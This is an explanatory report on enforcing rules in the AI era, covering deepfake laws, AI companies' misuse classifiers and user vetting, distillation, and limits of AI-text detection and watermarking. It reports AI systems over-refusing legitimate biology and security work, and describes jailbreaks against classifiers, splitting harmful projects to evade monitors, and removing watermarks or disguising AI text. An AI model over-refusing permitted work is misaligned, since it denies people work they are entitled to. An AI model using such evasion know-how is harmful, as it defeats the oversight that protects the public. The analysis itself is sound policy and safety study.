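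A platform doesn't have to work out whether the image is real, because it must remove real and fake images alike. It may still struggle to check in two days whether the person shown objects, or whether the image is intimate. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives it little reason to keep a doubtful image online. The platform faces a penalty if it wrongly refuses a request, but it is protected from lawsuits if it removes lawful material in good faith. The Act doesn't let users contest a removal, and it doesn't make people liable for knowingly false claims, whereas US copyright law does both.

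Critics feared that people would use the process to remove lawful images, such as news photographs or consensual pornography. The Act doesn't require platforms to report how many requests they receive or how many removals are mistakes, so there is no general error rate for its first six months. Counting complaints wouldn't give one either, because some users never learn why a post disappeared, and others won't want to argue publicly over a sexual image. Regulators could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of removals.

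### Banning the tool

The EU has gone further by banning some of the tools used to make deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus added it, in the same amendment that gave older systems more time to meet the marking duties in Article 50.

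A regulator can enforce a ban on nudification apps by testing the product, whereas enforcing a law against publishing fakes requires someone to examine a picture of unknown origin. If an app advertises that it removes clothes from photographs, an inspector can upload a photograph of a volunteer who has agreed to the test and see what comes back. The inspector knows the resulting picture is synthetic because the app produced it during the test.

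General-purpose image generators are a harder case, since people use them for many lawful purposes. One successful attempt by an inspector wouldn't show much about a product with millions of users, so a regulator would have to judge how well its safeguards work. Consent would also be a problem for the company, because its software can't determine from a photograph whether the person in it has agreed, and a user can claim that she has. The company could refuse every request to undress a recognisable person, but that would turn away a few people who want such a picture of themselves.

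A ban on supply also won't stop someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model from running it at home, and an anonymous seller outside the EU may ignore the law. The ban can still make such apps harder to find in app stores and search results, which matters if most users are teenagers with a phone and no technical skill. It doesn't help people whose pictures are already circulating, who still need a removal duty or a criminal law.

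### Who must prove that a recording is real

Recordings are also used as evidence in trials unrelated to deepfake laws. The party offering a recording in those trials usually wants the court to believe it, and the opponent may say that AI made it. In Cole's case, the prosecution offered the video as a fake, so it had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone had altered it. When prosecutors offer a recording as genuine, the court first decides only whether the jury may see it.

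Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for authenticating evidence. The party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. The jury then decides how much to believe it. According to FindLaw, these rules are older than deepfake technology, and courts still apply them to suspected deepfakes.

The Iowa Supreme Court did so under the state's similar rule in State v. Amyda. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it. The defendant argued that AI could have produced the video, and that prosecutors needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the court held circumstantial evidence was sufficient.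 The woman had recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence had cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

The court's answer seems right for this case, since a general fact about technology would otherwise exclude nearly every recording. But the woman's evidence would be less convincing if the suspected forger knew her. Someone with photographs of her bedroom and the man's tattoo might put both into a fake video, and because she was asleep, she couldn't say from memory whether the event had happened. Under the rule, a jury can consider such doubts, but the defendant may have to pay for an expert to raise them effectively.

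The federal judiciary has been considering a special rule. NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025), from an association of court leaders, reports that US courts were moving slowly and that the judiciary's advisory committee on evidence took up deepfakes in November 2024. A draft that the committee has discussed, Rule 901(c), would divide the work in two:

1. The party that calls a recording an AI fabrication must first present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. A general statement that deepfakes exist would not do.
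2. If it succeeds, the party offering the recording must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. This is a higher standard than the ordinary one.

The defendant in the Iowa case would have failed at the first step. The draft would help a party who could point to specific evidence, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way or a phone record that places the speaker elsewhere.

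The output of a deepfake detector might also count, but as with student essays, its value would depend on the detector's error rates and on how often challenged recordings are fake. If a judge makes it harder to challenge recordings without good grounds, a larger share of the challenged recordings will probably be fake, so a detector's flag would be more likely to be right. Maura Grossman, a researcher on law and technology, thinks courts shouldn't trust AI tools until scientists have done much more work, according to Thomson Reuters.

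A poor defendant may find even the first step hard. According to NAPCO, a forensic expert costs a few hundred dollars for hourly advice and several thousand for a project, and more in prominent cases. The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* warns that false evidence may be admitted because challenging it takes so much time and money. But if the rule required less of challengers, a rich litigant could force the other side to authenticate every genuine recording.

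In June 2026, the judge leading the work on the rule described a social media deepfake that showed him as a Nazi who had sentenced an executive "for being a Republican", according to Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule*.

### When the falsehood is the harm

The approach that works for intimate images doesn't work well for political recordings. A woman suffers much the same injury from a fake nude as from a real one, so the law can protect her without knowing which it is. But whether voters should see a recording that shows a candidate taking a bribe depends on whether it is real. A rule that required the candidate's consent would let her suppress genuine evidence of corruption. The TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves out matters of public concern, so its drafters saw a similar danger even with intimate images.

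Somebody therefore has to prove that the political recording is false, which is often easier than proving that AI made it. A diary, a hotel bill or witnesses who were in the room can show that a candidate never said the words. Defamation law already works this way. An American politician who sues must prove that the statement was false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility, but she doesn't have to prove what software the publisher used.

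Minnesota's law also requires proof of technical means. If legislators deleted that requirement, a hired impersonator would be as guilty as someone who cloned the candidate's voice. Prosecutors would have less to prove, but the law would cover more speech. California's law targeted only digital content, and a federal court still found it too broad, so a general ban on false recordings could be harder to defend. In the United States, limiting a law to AI may make it more acceptable to a court, even though it makes violations harder to prove.

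The other difficulty is that trials are slow. Nearly 17 months passed between Kramer's calls and his acquittal, and 19 months between Cole's post and his acquittal. A trial that slow can still punish a forger, but it can't correct a recording that spreads in the last week of a campaign. Platforms and newspapers have to decide within hours, often without an original or a witness. The quickest evidence they can get is the candidate's denial, which is weak evidence because a candidate who really took the bribe would deny it too.

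## Misuse rules at AI companies: judging requests or vetting users

A newspaper may have hours to decide whether a recording is real. An AI company has seconds to decide whether to answer a request, and it often knows little about the person who sent it. Companies usually enforce their usage policies in four ways:

1. They train the model itself to refuse forbidden requests.
2. They run classifiers, separate AI systems that read the request and the answer and can block the exchange or hand it to a weaker model.
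3. They review what an account has done over time.
4. They warn, slow down or ban users who seem to have broken the rules.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls trained refusals brittle, because there are many ways to get harmful answers out of a model that should refuse. A ban usually comes after the model has answered. Companies therefore depend heavily on classifiers, which can act while the model is still writing.

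### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic calls its system Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. Anthropic uses it to generate artificial conversations and trains the classifiers on them.

*Exstill* (2026), a technical review of how AI companies screen their traffic, gives the results for the first version. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), and the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

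The first version of Anthropic's system used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made the system harder to beat while using less computing power. An answer can look harmless unless it is read with the question, so Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both. This took 50% more computing power. Anthropic then added a smaller classifier that screens everything first and passes on only the most suspicious tenth or so. In the latest version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

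| System | Running cost (first design = 100) | Serious failures found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a full one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a full classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

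A serious failure is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence for the lower cost is much stronger than the evidence that the latest version is harder to beat. If the latest version were no better than the original pair, testers would still have found at most one serious failure in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The testers also attacked different Claude models in different rounds, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

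The paid testers found no universal jailbreak (one attack that gets detailed answers to all eight questions) for either of the two systems that use the least compute. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the reward scheme found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Hired testers' failure to find one therefore gives only a rough lower limit on what a determined attacker would need.

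The refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million requests, comes from a month in which the latest system ran in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If ten of every million requests came from people seeking help with such weapons, and the system caught all ten, 98% of its refusals would still go to other people. That is tolerable if a refused person only loses an answer, but a company that banned an account after every refusal would mostly ban innocent customers.

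OpenAI saves money in a similar way. According to *Exstill*, it uses small, fast classifiers to decide which traffic its slower "Safety Reasoner" should assess. It sometimes runs that assessment separately from the answer so that users don't have to wait, which means a harmful answer could go out before the check finishes.

### Releases that depend on the classifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a safety framework that ties a model's release to how dangerous the model is and how well it is protected. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as part of the stricter protections its framework calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's strongest models now depend on classifiers for any general release.

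In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the safeguards were ready. Fable 5's classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic tells the user.

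Testers had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access because of a US government export control directive. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that one jailbreak technique for getting round the classifiers had prompted the directive. According to the article, Fable 5 returned around 1 July, after almost three weeks off the market, with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

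The 99% figure describes one known technique, so it is weak evidence about the next one. It also doesn't account for users who keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user who made about 70 attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Account review matters because it can stop such a user after the fifth attempt. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch people before they use one at scale.

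OpenAI's framework has two ratings for cybersecurity ability, High and the more severe Critical. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) rates GPT-5.6 Sol High and says the company screens cybersecurity requests to it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, after it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI now lists GPT-6 Astra for customers without special approval, but with standard safeguards switched on.

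Each company judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's assessments "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides without saying in advance what result would have changed its mind. He still thinks most of the decisions are good and agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the next biology threshold.

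### Requests that look the same

A classifier that reads only the request cannot distinguish legitimate from harmful uses of a dual-use request. If a hospital's security engineer and a criminal type the same words, the classifier has to allow both requests or block both, however well Anthropic has trained it.

A harmful project can also consist of requests that are each harmless. Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, measured how much seeing the whole project helps a monitor spot harm. They took 582 harmful tasks that earlier researchers had split into innocent-looking steps, typically seven, and 583 harmless tasks with a similar structure. A language model played an AI agent carrying out each task and made up the results of the agent's actions. Language models acting as monitors then read the transcripts and rated how suspicious each one was.

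The table shows the results for monitors built on one model, Gemma 4, when they could flag at most 10% of the harmless tasks.

| What the monitor read | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole history, judging the purpose of the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole history, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
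| Passages that a first model picked out of the history | 93% | 50% |

With the history, the monitor missed about 4% of harmful tasks instead of 22%, but it often flagged them at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely if it came after the agent first did something harmful and before the agent achieved the harmful goal. Most mistimed flags came too early, on preparatory steps. This may be a smaller problem than it seems from the low percentages, because only one of the 21 early flags they inspected came before anything harmful had appeared in the transcript, and a company would usually rather stop an attack early than late.

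On most models tested, the monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues treat these as false positives because nothing harmful happened. A company would agree when deciding whether to block an answer, but it might want to know about the harmful request when deciding whether to review the user's account.

The monitors would produce far too many false alarms for ordinary use. If one task in 1,000 were harmful, and a monitor flagged 96% of harmful tasks and 10% of harmless ones, less than 1% of its flags would be correct. The benchmark may also overstate the monitors' accuracy, because one model wrote all the transcripts and nobody in them was trying to defeat a particular monitor. Even a perfect monitor would see only a user's history with one company, and a user can split a project between companies.

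### The case for improving the classifiers

Supporters can argue that classifiers check every request, including those from a trusted customer's stolen account. Users don't have to show a passport. Wrongly flagging a request can also do fairly little harm, since a Fable 5 user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of no answer.

The number of mistakes is falling too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the company admitted that some of those interventions caught harmless requests. It has since narrowed them in several steps:

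| Date in 2026 | Change that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| August | About 85% fewer blocks on harmless questions about basic biology and medicine |
| September (Fable 5.1) | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
| November (Fable 5.2) | About 55% fewer blocks overall: 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology |

Simply combining the two cybersecurity cuts would leave about 16% of the original interventions. This estimate is rough because the September figure covers one product and the November figure covers three.

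A company can reduce false refusals as far as it likes by permitting more, without improving its classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the September reduction in blocks to a rule change. The company began to let Fable look for weaknesses in software, though not write programs that exploit them. To judge the classifier, outsiders would also need to know how much real misuse it catches. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

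The safeguards still block requests from many legitimate researchers. Fable 5.2 doesn't answer requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) or most requests for help with biology research. The August change left virology and toxicology restricted (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

The safeguards also affect work unrelated to cybersecurity. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a programming test with no cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5.1, the same model, scored 60.9%. paddo also cites Anthropic's report on the model, in which every successful attack during testing ran on the weaker fallback model. The attackers therefore got less capable help, but companies need to protect the fallback model too.

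*BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to process toxin sequences and harmless biological sequences. Opus 4.8 distinguished usefully between them, refusing 76% of the toxin sequences and 7% of the harmless ones. Sonnet 5 refused 83% and 38% respectively, and Haiku 4.5 refused none. Even Opus 4.8's rates would cause problems for an ordinary laboratory. If 1% of the laboratory's sequences came from toxins, about nine in ten refusals would be of harmless ones.

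### The case for vetting users

The hospital's engineer and the criminal differ in who they are and what they have permission to do. Neither fact is in the request, but a company can check some of this information before giving anyone access. Supporters of vetted access say this is better than guessing strangers' purposes thousands of times a day.

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that having strong safeguards on Fable "allows us to make it available to all users". Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use it. Approval in one field needn't cover the other. Under the life sciences programme Anthropic announced for Mythos 5.1, for example, biologists got safeguards suited to professional research while all other safeguards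 stayed on.

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for general defensive work, and its Red tier adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity. OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login system:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
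| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but hardly changed the result, because the model itself still refused. OpenAI had to train another model before its vetted customers could do this work. The test contained only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with routine defence.

Companies that vet users have to guard against false names and stolen accounts. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants must pass a government ID check and bank-style identity checks. They must also sign in with a physical security key, so a thief who learns a password still can't use the account. OpenAI also uses monitoring and legal attestations.

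These checks are better at establishing who someone is than what she intends. A security consultant with a real passport and employer could still attack a company that never hired her. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the customer owns or has permission to test, but an ID check can't show who owns the target. OpenAI therefore keeps some safeguards for approved customers and warns that it may block requests that look abusive or ambiguous. Vetting reduces the share of bad actors among the people who make a dual-use request, so a company can set a looser threshold for them, but the company still needs the classifier.

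Vetting also produces mistakes. OpenAI says that its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. It also reports that it fixed a technical fault in the process, removed access from the people affected, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of success. OpenAI doesn't say in the notice whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed. A researcher turned away without an explanation is in much the same position as a student with an unexplained AI score, although she loses access to a tool rather than a degree.

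Some people can't apply at all. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals can't apply for the Red tier. Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to some US organisations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* criticises Mythos for widening the gap between "haves and have-nots in cybersecurity", because customers need both approval and a large budget.

Anthropic also offers the stronger model to some business customers without vetting each user. Pogorelec reports that those outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses. The product limits what they can ask the model to do, so Anthropic has fewer ambiguous requests to judge.

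### Keeping records, and models that nobody monitors

A company has to store a customer's history to review it. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to store all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and through other companies' platforms. It said the records would help it detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. It also promised not to train models on the records, to log each time staff looked at them, and to delete them after the 30 days in almost all cases.

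A hospital or a law firm may be unable to accept even that. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative in which customers keep the records on their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. Eligible customers could use Fable without any retention until the new system was ready. The new system protects confidential work, but it relies on customers to investigate their own staff, which is reasonable for a bank with a compliance department but much less so for a front company set up to misuse the model.

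Neither classifiers nor vetting can control an open-weight model that someone runs on his own computer. No company sees his requests, and he can remove the refusals the model was trained to give. The safeguards on Fable or Astra therefore matter only for things that open models can't yet do. OpenAI uses this as an argument for vetted access. It expects attackers to get similar abilities as the technology spreads, and wants defenders to find and repair weaknesses first. On that view, refusing a legitimate defender weakens security as well as inconveniencing him.

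### Harvesting answers or using the model heavily

Open models may catch up faster if their makers can train them on the outputs of stronger closed models, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models. To enforce the ban, they have to distinguish customers who are collecting answers to train a model from those who just ask a lot of questions.

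Just Security reports Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a single account may look ordinary. Some accounts may have been very active, but the best evidence probably came from what the accounts had in common. Harvesting Claude's answers also takes many requests, so a company has much more to examine than a single question.

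The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation on 8 September 2026. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the advisory as calling distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had identified. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year, according to TechRadar.

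According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies behind the advisory consider distillation a legitimate technique but object to coordinated extraction, misused accounts, proxy servers that hide where requests come from, and efforts to get round a provider's controls. Some of these are easier to prove than a plan to train a rival model. For example, a false name on an account breaks the rules whatever the account is used for.

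Companies and governments have tried or proposed several remedies:

- Anthropic passes requests that look like distillation to a weaker Claude model. An honest customer whom it flags by mistake still gets an answer, but because Anthropic announces the switch, a harvester also learns that the classifier has noticed him.
- Anthropic has also removed a conversation-editing feature for new developer accounts, because distillers had used it to extract Claude's reasoning. This needs no detector, but the change will disrupt a small number of legitimate customers when it reaches existing accounts.
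- The US State Department asked its diplomats to raise the problem with other governments. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the American government's plans would worry China's AI companies.

Providers could also extend the identity checks they use for security researchers to every large customer. That would make it harder to open thousands of fake accounts, but it would also mean more delay and paperwork for honest businesses. It would do less against a harvester who buys access through a genuine company, because the account name would be real and the provider would again have to judge the traffic.

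## Whether the categories can still be told apart

Supervised exams, consent laws and identity checks reduce reliance on detectors, but an AI company still has to judge its traffic and a conference still has to judge its reviews. How well they can do this depends on how much permitted and prohibited cases differ in the evidence they can see. A dual-use request is worded the same whether its purpose is legitimate or harmful. It is less clear how much AI-generated text and images differ from human work, and researchers have studied this by proving limits that apply to every possible detector and by testing existing ones.

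### A limit on every detector

For every essay that might be handed in, there is a probability that a student would write it and a probability that a language model would. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between these two probabilities across all essays. TV is 0 if students and models are equally likely to produce each essay, and 1 if no essay could come from both.

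TV limits what any detector can achieve:

1. A detector flags some of the essays on the list. Its detection rate is the chance that a model's essay is among them, and its false positive rate is the chance that a student's essay is.
2. Subtracting one from the other gives the sum, over the flagged essays, of the model's probability minus the student's.
3. That sum is largest if the detector flags exactly those essays that a model is more likely to produce than a student.
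4. Both columns of probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the model gains over the student on those essays, the student gains over the model on the rest. Each gain is half of all the differences, which is TV.

For any detector, therefore,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, which equals the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. At a false positive rate of *f*, the detection rate can't exceed *f* + TV, and it can't exceed 1. Averaging gives

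AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Sadasivan and colleagues call even the best detector unreliable once the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text falls below 0.2. Such a detector would miss most violators, but most of its flags could still be correct. For example, if a fifth of essays were AI-written and the detector caught 21% of them at a 1% false positive rate, 84% of its flags would be correct.

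The formula doesn't give the size of TV for real essays, but a good test result sets a minimum. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents and flagged no human ones, so TV for that collection must be close to 0.97 or higher. A poor result proves much less, because the detector may be missing differences that exist. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an open detector caught 36% of AI text in languages other than English, while Pangram caught 71% of the same texts.

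Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a detector could avoid all errors only if TV were exactly 1, meaning that no person could have written anything a model might produce. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) quotes a claim that "perfect AI detection is mathematically impossible". That is almost certainly true for ordinary prose, but few rules need a perfect detector.

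Schnell's more serious objection is that no single set of probabilities describes all human writing. The probabilities differ between a schoolchild in an exam, a lawyer and a scientist writing in a second language, and they also differ between AI models and prompts. A detector for general use has to separate every kind of human writing from every kind of AI writing, including the most similar pairs. He cites a study in which detectors built for one graduate admissions test separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. That doesn't contradict the 2023 test in which detectors flagged 61.3% of non-native speakers' essays, since the two studies compared different writers and different detectors. When the 2023 researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of those essays, the share flagged fell to 11.6%.

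### Longer texts and more samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that detection can still work when the total variation distance (TV) is small, because an enforcer can look at more text. Even if single sentences by people and by a model differ only slightly, TV for a collection of independent sentences approaches 1 as the collection grows. A good detector needs on the order of 1/TV² sentences, where TV is the distance for one sentence, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the text needed.

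For example, suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of people's, and a detector relies only on counting it. The table shows how many sentences the detector needs to catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human texts.

| Share of AI sentences with the phrase | Share of human sentences | TV for one sentence | Sentences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | about 80 |
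| 55% | 45% | 0.1 | about 320 |
| 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.05 | about 1,300 |

Eighty sentences make an essay of perhaps 1,600 words, while 1,300 sentences would fill a short book. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether more text makes detection easier, using news articles and encyclopedia passages. When a simple classifier was given two independent passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing made detection harder, but longer passages still helped.

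The calculation assumes that sentences are independent, but the sentences of an essay share an author and a subject. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second theorem for sentences that depend on each other, in which case detection requires more sentences. Even a longer essay may not help a student whose habits resemble the model's. If she uses the phrase in 60% of her sentences, writing more only makes the detector more likely to flag her work wrongly. Their main example is a social media account with many posts, where an investigator can keep collecting text, whereas a marker with one 200-word answer has no more to collect.

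Schnell suggests changing what the enforcer observes. A detector works only from the finished essay, but an examiner can ask the student about it and choose each question based on the previous answer. The examiner can pick questions that a student who understands the essay would answer differently from one who doesn't, which increases the distance between the two cases. The same mathematics that limits detectors therefore supports the supervised assessments that many educators favour.

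### Whether every watermark can be removed

A watermark also increases TV. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that no watermark can be *strong*, meaning that nobody with limited computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the text. The proof covers watermarks with secret keys, but it rests on two assumptions about the person removing the mark:

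- He can judge whether a changed text answers the prompt as well as the original did.
- He can make small random changes that fairly often preserve quality, and enough of them will lead, in a reasonable time, to any part of the range of good answers.

The new text doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. A cheating student only needs a different essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved. They also accept that *weak* watermarks, which only have to survive limited changes such as copying and pasting, can still be useful.

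*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the two assumptions on three academic watermarks and found that neither held well. After up to 1,000 small changes to a text, language models could still tell which of two originals it came from in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human raters. Attempts to remove the watermarks succeeded 26% of the time, and about 10% once people rejected texts that had got worse.

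The success rates are better evidence than the test of origins, because a text can keep its subject and outline while losing its mark. The rates come from models that are now old, and Zhang and colleagues' prediction was about better models. Someone who wants to cheat may not need the general method anyway, because replacing a quarter of the words hid most of OpenAI's marks.

### Are AI and human writing converging?

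The limit on detectors will tighten as models improve only if better models write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues assume they can, and support this with an experiment on four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. They couldn't compute the total variation distance over all possible texts, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated distance from human web text fell as the model grew. They found the same trend with small networks trained on artificial data.

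This is weak evidence about current chatbots. Sorting words into five groups discards most of the differences a detector could use. GPT-2 is also a *base model*, trained only to predict the next word of existing text, so it learned to imitate that text. Companies train their chatbots further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, and this changes how the chatbots write.

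*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base models and their further-trained versions the same openings from human-written texts to continue. The further-trained versions wrote text that was less like the human originals, and nearly all detectors flagged it more often. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a detector trained on text from eight versions of a model. The detector was right 97.33% of the time on the base version and 100% of the time on some of the others. A model can therefore become more capable without becoming harder to detect.

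But not all AI text has this recognisable style. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) found that text from base models mostly escapes commercial detectors and would probably escape watermarks too. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Pangram recognised 97% of the passages that models wrote from a prompt, but only 3% of those by models given extra training.

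Prompts can change the style as well. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared students' messages in private group chats with messages by current models told to imitate such a chat. The models' messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students'. Most of the language models acting as judges still took long words and a formal, noun-heavy style as signs of AI, although here those traits were more typical of the students' messages.

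Researchers have also tested whether text from newer models is harder to detect, with conflicting results. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) used general language models as detectors. These detectors were right about 80% of the time on a collection that included text by Llama 3.3 and 73% of the time on one that included text by the newer Claude Opus 4.7, although newer models were also better detectors. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that text from newer models was, if anything, easier to detect, probably because its detectors had trained on text from similar models. Neither result isolates the effect of a model's age.

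Convergence could also come from people writing more like AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* ran Pangram on published abstracts from two periods. Pangram flagged none from 2013–15 but 14.9% from 2023–25, with rates ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Some of the researchers whose abstracts were flagged probably used AI, and others may have picked up its style from reading it often. Nobody recorded how they wrote, so the figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

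### Edited and disguised text

The best detectors do well on unaltered text, but their results on altered text depend heavily on who altered it and how. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* had a model write new abstracts from scientific articles and rewrite existing ones, then ran them all through a commercial tool that disguises AI text. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) put AI-written peer reviews through a tool from the same company.

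| Text | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews that AI wrote | 97–100% | 96–97% |
| Abstracts that AI wrote from the article | 97% | 84–85% |
| Human abstracts that AI rewrote | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| AI-written reviews, disguised | 45%, and a further 48% as "mixed" | 87% |
| AI-written and AI-rewritten abstracts, disguised | under 4% | about 4% |

The two disguise results are so far apart that a university relying on the abstracts would conclude that anyone can evade detection for the price of a subscription, while one relying on the reviews would conclude that nearly everyone gets caught. The abstracts were shorter than the reviews, and the researchers may have used different versions or settings of the tool and the detectors, but neither study shows which of these differences mattered. The study of abstracts also didn't check whether the disguised ones still made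 scientific sense, and a disguise that ruins the content wouldn't help a cheat much.

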